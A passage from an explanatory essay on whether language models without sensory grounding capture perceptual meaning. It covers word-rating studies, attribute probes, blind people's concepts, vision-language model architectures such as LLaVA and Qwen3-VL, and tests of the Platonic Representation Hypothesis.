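
| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (good or bad) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal (exciting or calm) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Dominance (feeling of control) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
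| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the seven scales that do not concern a sense or a movement. On the scales that do, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. The difference appeared in both concrete and abstract words.

People also disagree with each other, so a correlation below 1 does not by itself mean a model falls short. To account for this, Xu and colleagues compared single runs of the models with individual people. GPT-4 agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed with one another on vision, touch, taste, internal sensations and actions with the hand or arm. It agreed less well on hearing, smell and actions with other parts of the body. GPT-3.5 fell short on all eleven scales for senses and movements.

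GPT-4's training included images, and GPT-3.5's did not. To see whether this explains the improvement, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale is related to the vision scale in human ratings. GPT-4 had improved more on scales more closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales. The pattern was weaker when they used another scale in place of vision, and absent or negative when that scale had little connection to vision. Xu and colleagues suggest that visual training also helped with related scales such as touch.

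This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. A simpler explanation could also account for part of the pattern, because imageability and vision had the most room to improve. GPT-3.5 scored below 0.3 on both, while valence could hardly rise above 0.90. It is also odd that GPT-3.5 did so much worse on imageability than on concreteness, since people tend to rate the two similarly. The model may have applied one of the scales incorrectly.

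The final version of *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also compares how words relate to each other across several scales at once. Pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, for example, but pasta is closer to noodles in looks and taste. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, the models were most similar to people on the scales unrelated to the senses, less similar on those for the senses, and least similar on those for movement. The study adds a second pair of models, Google's PaLM and Gemini, and Gemini, the one trained on images, was again more similar to people. Gemini is also newer than PaLM, so this pair has the same weakness as the first. A later section discusses a better test, which compares one model before and after image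 training.

### Whether ratings show how a model represents a word

The number a model writes as a rating may reveal little about how it represents the word. Xu and colleagues first asked models how strongly "you" experience something, but got replies that the models had no body. They then asked how strongly "human beings" experience it, so the ratings are predictions about people.

Xu and colleagues reply that a model still has to use its internal representations to answer. That is true, but the model may not use those representations for anything else. It could have learned that people strongly associate flowers with smell without using that information when it writes about flowers. The human ratings are public, so a model may also have seen them during training, though memorisation is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's 0.27 on vision.

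Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared ratings with what models write when they aren't asked to rate anything. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. Someone asked about "art" might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. Another language model then sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and word associations. For each kind, the researchers calculated whether the nouns that drew a large share of such answers from models also did so from people.

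The models' answers about abstract nouns mostly did not match people's. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. Models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They mentioned senses and movement about as often as people, but for different nouns. A second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and a different set of categories, gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people. Sorting three models' answers by hand changed the average correlation by only 0.014.

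The same 21 models did much better at rating words. On 751 nouns and 14 scales, including colour, taste and emotion, the best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models scored higher. So models that can estimate how strongly a word relates to emotion do not mention emotion where people would. This supports the objection to ratings. However, developers train these models to give informative replies, so the dictionary-like lists in their free answers may partly reflect that training.

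A model's poor ratings also do not show that it lacks the information. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on two versions of Google's Gemma 3. For most scales, they found a feature whose activity across words correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. They found such features even for the senses, where the models' written ratings were far worse than people's. Amplifying the best feature for a scale increased the model's related answers by 5.3% for the senses and 14.7% for social matters.

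These features are promising but not conclusive. The researchers selected the best match from many candidates, which tends to inflate a correlation, and some of the features also responded to unrelated words. Both versions of Gemma 3 accept images, so the features do not show what text alone can produce. Leading models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also accept images. If anything, this makes the poor match in the free answers more striking, because image training did not remove it.

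Two other findings suggest that ratings depend on more than a fixed store of knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings of senses and movements substantially improved the models' ratings. Part of the original shortfall may therefore have come from how the models used the scale. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* discusses an experiment by Suresh and colleagues (2023) in which people organised tools, reptiles and amphibians similarly across tasks, while the language models' organisation varied with the task.

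### Reading attributes from the vectors

A probe doesn't depend on what a model writes, though it has the limits described in the first section. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) trained linear probes on language models and on image encoders, which turn images into vectors. The probes had to predict which of 1,854 everyday objects have each of 278 attributes, such as being green, growing on trees or tasting sweet. A language model's vector for an object came from the object's name in ten sentences, and an image encoder's came from photographs of the object.

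The score in this table is F1, which rises when a probe finds the right objects and falls when it includes wrong ones. Oneata and colleagues subtracted the score a probe would get by guessing.

| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP with random weights | none | 15.4 |
| GloVe, with one fixed vector per word | text | 39.1 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 |
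| CLIP's image encoder | images with text | 48.4 |
| Gemma, with 2 billion parameters | text | 49.8 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 50.1 |

The text-only Gemma performs almost as well as the best encoder trained on both text and images. On a second set of 65 attributes, which people had rated for 155 of the objects, Gemma had the smallest error of any model. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the representations of grounded and ungrounded models do not measurably differ, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for the question at hand. By that standard, grounding matters very little for these attributes.

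The probes may not detect the attributes themselves. Every object that tastes sweet is food, and food is easy to recognise in a photograph, so a probe can do well on sweetness by detecting food. A probe for eating grass can do well by detecting certain animals. Oneata and colleagues found that probes did better on attributes whose objects mostly belong to one category, with a correlation of about 0.55 for most models. This would also explain why image encoders did surprisingly well on what objects are for, which photographs often don't show.

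The labels are another weak point. GPT-4o supplied most of them, and the number of objects labelled as tasting good rose from 28 in the original human data to 335. Oneata and colleagues checked ten attributes and found that GPT-4o had kept 94% to 100% of the labels people wrote, but this check could not detect labels that it had wrongly added.

People also produced both sets of attributes in response to words. The attributes include lemons being yellow, but not the exact shade of a particular lemon, which writers rarely record. Models could therefore score similarly on these tests and still differ greatly in the kind of detail that only an image provides.

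### What people born blind know about appearance

Blind people's judgements of which colours are similar often correlate well with those of sighted people, though with more variation among blind people. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, cites this as evidence against the view, held by philosophers such as John Locke, that a person born blind could not understand colour.

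Trott also describes a 2021 study by Judy Kim and others, who asked blind and sighted people for the usual colour of various objects. Blind people agreed with each other less than sighted people did. But the two groups did equally well at judging how likely two objects of the same kind are to share a colour. Both knew that two strawberries or two stop signs probably match and that two pairs of trousers may not. Some blind participants wrongly thought that polar bears had black fur, but they gave a sensible reason, that black absorbs heat in the cold.

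Blind people's knowledge of how animals look is patchier. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared how blind and sighted people group animals by colour, size, height, shape and texture. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes the two groups' answers as broadly similar, with notable differences. For example, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. The same paper describes an experiment by Connolly and others in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, which could rate emotion when asked but did not mention it where people would.

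Researchers disagree about how blind people learn these things. Kim, Bedny and others think that people combine what they hear with an understanding of causes and categories. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers without being told. In reply to the animal study, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that the statistics of text already contain much of this knowledge. Results from language models support this, since BERT could only have learned its colour groups from text, but they do not show that people learn the same way. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A blind person has to learn from far less language, and inference could make up the difference.

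Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable. A blind person can learn the size and shape of many things by touch, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out, so their accurate knowledge of shape is not evidence that language was enough. The differences between blind and sighted people are consistent with this. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, which asked participants to express words through silent gestures, blind people produced a gesture less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle. The groups did not differ in how often they produced a gesture for objects that people handle, but sighted people often combined several gestures for these objects while blind people typically made only one. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts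 emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups differed more in how they judged similarities among birds and mammals than among places, which a blind person can walk through.

Colour allows a fairer comparison between blind people and text-only models, because touch and hearing do not normally reveal it. But a blind child who hears that bananas are yellow may be holding one and already know its weight, smell and taste, while a text-only model has to learn about the fruit itself from text, not just its colour.

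## How images are turned into vectors a language model can read

A language model cannot process an image's pixels directly, because its layers work on vectors of a fixed width. In the most common approach, an *image encoder* turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a *connector* maps those vectors to the width of the language model, and the language model processes them together with the text.

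LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple open example. It combines the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with Vicuna, a text-only chat model. The steps below use the sizes from the 7-billion-parameter version of its successor, LLaVA-1.5, and the input image is a photograph of a river that has broken its lower bank.

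### From pixels to visual tokens

The program first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a method that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed to work well at large scale. If the image has height $H$ and width $W$, and each patch has side $P$, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{336 \times 336}{14^2} = 24^2 = 576$$

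Each patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder multiplies this list $x_i$ by a learned matrix $E$ and adds a learned vector $p_i$ for the patch's position:

$$z_i = x_i E + p_i$$

Each resulting vector has 1,024 numbers. The vectors pass through 24 layers of attention and feed-forward blocks, much like those of a language model, except that every patch can attend to all the others. The final vector for a patch of brown water can therefore contain information about the half-submerged fence at the other end of the picture.

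The connector comes next. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix:

$$h_i = W z_i^{\text{out}}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{out}}$ is the encoder's output for patch $i$, and $W$ is now the connector's matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses two matrices with a non-linear function between them, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found slightly better than one in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Each result $h_i$ is called a *visual token* and has 4,096 numbers, as many as one of Vicuna's word embeddings. It can be any vector the connector produces, whereas a word embedding is always a row of the embedding matrix.

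The program puts the visual tokens in front of the text embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_T$:

$$[h_1, \dots, h_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_T]$$

From here on, the language model treats all of them as ordinary positions, so its architecture needs no changes, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out. The caption "The river broke its lower bank" was seven tokens long in the first section, so the photograph takes up about 82 times as many positions. Even the long captions Krojer and colleagues used to train their connectors averaged only 167 words.

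As with words, each image position can be influenced only by earlier positions, so the vectors at the photograph's 576 positions can depend on the user's question only if the question comes before the image. LLaVA's training data placed the question before or after the image at random.

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only the connector, using 595,000 images with captions, so that the language model gave the captions a higher probability. In the second, they also adjusted the language model. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples for this stage, producing questions and answers about images from captions and the coordinates of objects, without receiving the images themselves.

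### Resolution and position

Resizing can destroy information before the image reaches the encoder. In a square photograph 4,000 pixels wide, the letters on a road sign might be 40 pixels high. After the photograph is resized to 336 pixels wide, they are about three pixels high, and no later step can recover them.

In 2023, open CLIP encoders accepted images of at most 336 by 336 pixels. Liu and colleagues handled larger images by splitting them into tiles, encoding each tile separately and adding a shrunken copy of the whole image. At 448 by 448 pixels, their 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.6% to 57.5% on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, and from 61.3% to 62.5% on questions about text in images. An object that crosses the edge of a tile reaches the language model in pieces, which is one reason to include the shrunken copy.

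Alibaba's open Qwen models let the number of visual tokens grow with the image instead. Since Qwen2-VL, the number has increased in small steps as images get larger, while the InternVL models add a whole tile at a time, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The 2-billion-parameter version uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so one token covers 32 by 32 pixels and an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens.

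Other connectors reduce the number of vectors further to save computation. Some average neighbouring vectors, which can cut LLaVA's 576 tokens to 144. BLIP-2 uses a Q-Former, in which a fixed set of learned queries collects information from all the encoder's vectors, and passes on just 32 tokens. This reduction can hurt performance. *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Visual Token Grouping* (2024) compared LLaVA-1.5 with a version that used a Q-Former, and the Q-Former version did worse on five of six tests.

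The patches form a grid, but the language model receives them as a sequence. LLaVA lists them row by row, so the patch directly below another comes 24 places later. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are adjacent in the sequence, although they lie at opposite edges of the picture. Ordinary rotary embeddings encode only distance in the sequence, so the language model depends on the encoder's vectors for much of the layout. The encoder's position vectors $p_i$ also start with no information about rows and columns and have to acquire it in training. Qwen3-VL gives the language model separate time, height and width coordinates for each visual token. These coordinates rotate different pairs of numbers in the queries and keys.

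The information the encoder keeps from a photograph depends mostly on what its training rewarded. The size of the encoder's output is not the main constraint, because the output contains 589,824 numbers and the resized photograph only 338,688.

### Encoders trained with captions and encoders trained on images alone

CLIP learned from 400 million images with text from the internet. Its training takes a batch of $N$ images and their captions, computes one vector $u_i$ for each image and one vector $t_j$ for each caption, and rewards the model for matching them correctly:

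$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot t_i / \tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i \cdot t_j / \tau}}$$

The loss $L$ is small when each image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions. $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP adds the same kind of loss for matching each caption to its image. A batch of four images and their captions has four correct pairs and twelve wrong ones. SigLIP, which many newer models use, instead classifies each pair separately as a match or not.

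If an image's caption is only "flooded river", CLIP's training loss does little to make the encoder preserve the number of fence posts in the image. The loss also scores a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA uses the 576 patch vectors, which CLIP's training shapes only indirectly.

DINOv2 trains without any text. It builds on the method of its predecessor, DINO, which gives two networks differently cropped or altered copies of the same image and trains one to predict the other's output. This favors information that stays the same across the copies, whether or not anyone would put it in a caption.

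Image encoders trained with captions tend to work better in vision-language models than those trained on images alone. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector between frozen models and had GPT-4o rate the resulting captions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 6.8 with CLIP or SigLIP as the encoder and 4.4 with DINOv2. These encoders also differ in how much data they were trained on, so training with captions may not explain the whole gap.

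In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP encoder, which learns from captions, and a DINO encoder, which doesn't, with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, then put each into LLaVA-1.5. On questions that required reading text in an image, CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0%. On general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts, the two were within 0.3 points of each other. Captions therefore seem to help with reading text, perhaps because they often repeat the words in the picture, but not much with the other tasks at this scale.

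Even the advantage that encoders trained with text have in reading words in images may not last with more data. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained Web-DINO, an encoder with 7 billion parameters, on images alone. Web-DINO matched SigLIP and SigLIP 2 at answering questions about images with a fifth of the data, and it improved on DINOv2 most on text and charts. However, Web-DINO is much larger than most encoders, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

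An encoder that recognises objects well may still work poorly with a language model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 encoders with each of three small language models and trained all 210 combinations. An encoder's accuracy at classifying images had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.60 with the combined model's performance. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.90 for a measure of whether images that the encoder represents as similar have captions that the language model also represents as similar.

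### One linear map between two frozen models

Researchers knew before LLaVA that the connector could be very simple. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, and trained one linear layer between them to produce captions. With CLIP as the image encoder, that layer had about 12.6 million weights.

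The table compares three image encoders. BEIT was trained to predict hidden parts of images, NF-ResNet-50 to sort images into named classes, and CLIP to match images with captions. For each encoder, the table shows how often GPT-J's caption named the right animal out of 50 kinds, and how often GPT-J correctly answered questions about images after four examples.

| Encoder | Right animal | Questions answered |
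|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | 37.0% |

The animal names are good evidence that information about the image reached GPT-J. The question-answering scores are much weaker evidence, since CLIP added only 3.3 points to what GPT-J scored by guessing without an image, and BEIT lowered the score. When BEIT led to the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one, so its vectors seem to have conveyed an animal's appearance better than its kind. Training BEIT further on named classes raised its score on one captioning test from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. This supports the view that labels, rather than architecture, explain most of the difference between BEIT and CLIP.

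A linear map can rotate, stretch and discard directions, but it cannot compute new non-linear features. The encoder's vectors must therefore have already contained the information GPT-J used, in a form that a linear map could extract. GPT-J was trained only on text, so its layers could already turn suitable vectors into relevant words. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the image encoder and GPT-J represent concepts in structurally similar ways.

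The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. The map was trained specifically to produce good captions, so it could discard anything in the image that captions leave out. The best results also came from encoders whose own training had involved words. GPT-J then processes the mapped vectors through many non-linear layers before producing a caption, so those vectors need not resemble word embeddings.

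In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied a model with a linear connector between frozen CLIP and frozen Gemma-2-2b-it. Sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma's text vectors described the image vectors poorly in the early layers and well only from about layer 18 of 26. A linear map between frozen models therefore shows that the language model can use the image vectors, but not that the two spaces have the same structure throughout.

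### Other designs

Developers have also tried designs in which image information enters the language model differently.

| Design | Examples | Where image information first enters | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and connector | LLaVA, Qwen3-VL | At the input, as visual tokens | The connector, then usually the language model and sometimes the encoder |
| Cross-attention | Flamingo | At the first added layer inside the model | The added layers and a module that condenses the image |
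| Discrete codes | Chameleon, Emu3 | At the embedding matrix | The language model, after separate training of the image tokeniser |
| Raw patches | Fuyu-8B | At the input, after one matrix | The whole model |
| Two paths | BAGEL, Janus-Pro | At the input, by a different route for each task | The shared language model and its connectors |

**Cross-attention.** DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, keeps image vectors out of the token sequence. It inserts new layers between those of a frozen language model, in which the queries come from the text positions and the keys and values from the image. A gate $\alpha$ controls how much each new layer adds:

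$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttn}(x_i, Z)$$

Here $Z$ stands for the image vectors. Because $\alpha$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly like the original language model. Image patches take up no positions in the text sequence, but the image vectors also do not pass through the language model's own layers, so only the text positions can use them in further computation.

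**Discrete codes.** Chameleon and Emu3 turn an image into integers. An image tokeniser computes a vector for each part of the image and replaces it with the number of the nearest entry $b_k$ in a learned list, the codebook:

$$c_i = \arg\min_k \lVert z_i - b_k \rVert$$

These numbers join the text vocabulary, and each has its own row in the embedding matrix. The language model can then produce an image as it produces a sentence, by predicting one code after another, and a decoder turns the codes back into pixels. The disadvantage is that rounding loses detail, since a code from a list of 8,192 carries at most 13 bits, while the pixels of a 14-by-14 patch take up 4,704 bits. Developers also tend to train image tokenisers mainly to reconstruct the picture, which favours appearance over meaning, though Yang and colleagues note that some recent ones also learn from captions.

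Adept's Fuyu-8B, from 2023, had no image encoder. A single matrix turned each raw image patch into a vector of the width the language model uses, and the language model's layers did the rest of the processing an encoder normally does. This design doesn't require a fixed input size and keeps information that a separately trained encoder would discard, but the language model has to learn to detect even edges and textures.

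BAGEL and Janus-Pro use one set of image vectors for understanding images and another for generating them, with a shared language model. They separate the two because answering a question about a photograph mainly requires knowing what is in it, while generating one requires specifying exactly how it looks. The same photograph can therefore enter the language model as quite different vectors, depending on the task. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* had to compute a separate direction for each set when it compared image and text vectors in these models.

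Many recent open models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL and IBM's Granite vision models, still use an encoder and a connector, but their developers train more of the system than LLaVA's did. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on more than 2 trillion. Qwen3.5 also has an image encoder, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), it learned from mixed text, images and video instead of starting as a finished text-only model.

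Qwen3-VL also adds image information inside the language model, instead of sending it all through the input as earlier versions did. It takes vectors from three depths of the encoder, maps each set with its own connector and adds the results to the residual stream at the image positions in the first three layers. This technique, DeepStack, gives the language model access to simpler visual features that the encoder's last layer may have discarded, without adding tokens. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the original DeepStack instead used the extra layers to add close-up crops of the image at higher resolution.

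### Speech

Speech can enter a language model in similar ways. A program typically converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and an audio encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. The encoder of OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, produces 50 vectors per second, so a 2.5-second recording of "The river broke its lower bank" would give 125 vectors, compared with seven text tokens. A connector maps the audio vectors to the width of the language model, often after merging neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence. Other systems, such as Kyutai's Moshi, use discrete audio codes, which the language model can also predict to produce speech. Both methods can preserve the speaker's tone and accent, unlike a system that first transcribes the speech and gives the language model only the text.

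## Whether text-trained and image-trained models form the same representation

A single linear map can convert an image encoder's vectors into inputs for a language model trained without images. This would be easier to explain if the two models already represented things in similar ways before they were connected. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that as neural networks improve, they converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever their modality or training objective. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who know the outside world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same events.

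Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect text-trained and image-trained models to converge on the same representation. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks than for a model that does one. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these representations. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep large models from settling on complicated ones of their own.

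### An idealised world

Their mathematical argument concerns a simplified world of separate events, some of which tend to happen close together in time. Every event produces exactly one image and one phrase, and no two events share either. A network receives pairs of images and learns to distinguish pairs from nearby moments from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best solution gives each image $x$ a vector $f(x)$ such that

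$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction is how often two images occur close together divided by how often they would do so by chance, and $c$ is a constant. If a flooded river and a broken fence occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their dot product is log 4, about 1.39, plus $c$. Each event has its own phrase, so the two phrases also occur together four times as often as chance predicts. A second network trained only on the phrases therefore learns the same dot products, up to a constant.

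Colour provides some evidence, outside the idealised world, that text and images lead to similar representations. BERT groups colour words roughly as people group colours, and Huh and colleagues recovered much the same grouping by counting which colours occur together in small photographs.

Real images and captions do not match one to one. The caption "flooded river" fits thousands of photographs, for example. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives. They note that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put in a picture. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. Imperfect agreement is therefore compatible with a weaker form of the hypothesis, as long as the models differ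 because their inputs contain different information.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models would not by itself show that they represent reality. Models could share a structure because their training data contain the same accidental patterns.

### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis on real models, researchers need a score that works for vectors of different widths with unrelated axes. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* does this by comparing lists. Suppose there are 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. The image model turns every image into a vector, and the language model does the same for every caption. For each pair, one list contains the $k$ images closest to its image, and the other contains the $k$ captions closest to its caption. The score is the share of items that the two lists have in common, averaged over all $n$ pairs:

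$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

The image model's ten neighbours for the flooded river might include other rivers, a muddy field and a canal. The language model's ten might include rivers, a storm and a dam. If two items are on both lists, this pair scores 0.2.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an average neighbour overlap of 0.135 between the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, which means the two models share an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, since each neighbour on one model's list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being on the other's.

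Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had higher alignment scores with image models. More detailed captions also raised the scores, and CLIP's image encoder scored higher than encoders trained without text. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. However, the highest score between a language model and an image model was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the study left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

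### Similarity that comes from the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, unrelated to what models have learned, why larger models can look more alike.

The width of the vectors can inflate similarity scores. Many studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of only the nearest neighbours. When the vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of items, even independent random vectors get a positive CKA score. In the tests of whether text-trained and image-trained models form the same representation, some vectors had eight times as many dimensions as there were images.

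Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity between two models. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 24 and 12 layers give 288 comparisons, while models with 80 and 40 layers give 3,200. The best of 3,200 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 288, even if all the scores are due to chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, repeat the whole search for the best layers, and record the score. After many shuffles they find the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

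$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with how good the language model was. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

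Raw CKA scores need a baseline because two models can score high without any training. For language models alone, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones.

### From a thousand candidates to fifteen million

The neighbour score survives this correction, but in a small collection some neighbours may have little in common with the original image, because ten out of 1,024 images are the nearest 1%. In a collection of millions, a photograph of a car can have a neighbour that shows a car in the same pose, while the caption closest to the photograph's own may name the same model of car in any pose. The two neighbours then belong to different image-caption pairs, even though both are good matches.

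Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the collection in which the models could find neighbours.

| Candidates | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With 15 million candidates, the two models shared an average of 0.08 neighbours out of ten, or about one for every twelve queries. Agreement between models of the same modality was much more stable. As the number of candidates grew to a million, the score with one neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. The larger number of candidates therefore does not by itself explain the drop between text and images. The drop also appeared with other image and language models, and between text and video or audio.

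The score remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which for 15 million candidates means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours. Text-trained and image-trained models therefore agree somewhat on which items are broadly similar, but hardly at all on which are most similar.

One might suspect that the scores fell because agreement by chance is rarer in a large collection. Correcting for chance changes little:

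$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

This lowers 0.135 to 0.126 and leaves 0.008 practically unchanged, so most of the drop remains.

A defender of the hypothesis could point out that 0.008 is far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance, but with ten neighbours out of 15 million, chance is 0.0000007, so the multiple is about 12,000. They reply that identical representations would agree on neighbours at every level of detail, so a large multiple of a tiny number does not amount to convergence. This seems right, but agreement on the nearest 1% alone would produce a lower score than 0.008. Two models that shared the same 150,000 nearest neighbours, but whose ten nearest were a random draw from them, would score only 0.00007. Some of the excess probably comes from duplicates. In the examples Koepke and colleagues show, most matches that survive in the large collections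 are near-copies that their filter missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer scored clearly higher when the test used ten neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models' scores levelled off instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by measures closer to text prediction. They kept the image model fixed in this test. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result, but nobody has yet tested what happens when the language and image models improve together.

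The original test gave every image one caption. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with eleven generated captions for each image and another with twelve generated images for each caption. The scores fell as they added captions or images. They attribute this largely to the measure, because twelve images generated from the same caption tend to be each other's nearest neighbours, displacing the images that belong to similar captions.

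Wikipedia captions are often short, so the language model may lack information. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe each of a million images in about 500 words. The scores were higher overall but still fell as the collection grew.

The researchers then used ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model. The agreement between a language model's ranking and DINOv2's stopped improving once descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, at only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models. On CKA, a similarity measure that gives most weight to the few directions along which the vectors vary most, the figure was 83% to 92%. When the researchers kept only the top three of these directions in each model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75, which fell to 0.55 when they added all the others. Models of the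 same modality agreed on the weaker directions, so those directions were not noise.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share coarse categories but organise the details differently, though one of their results fits this poorly. When they compared rankings only within single classes, such as photographs of one breed of dog, agreement between text and image models reached 77% to 85% of that between two image models, a higher share than for the whole collection. With long descriptions, the models therefore also seem to share part of the order inside a category. The evidence against a single common representation is strong, but the models probably share more than coarse categories.

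### What a fitted map can find

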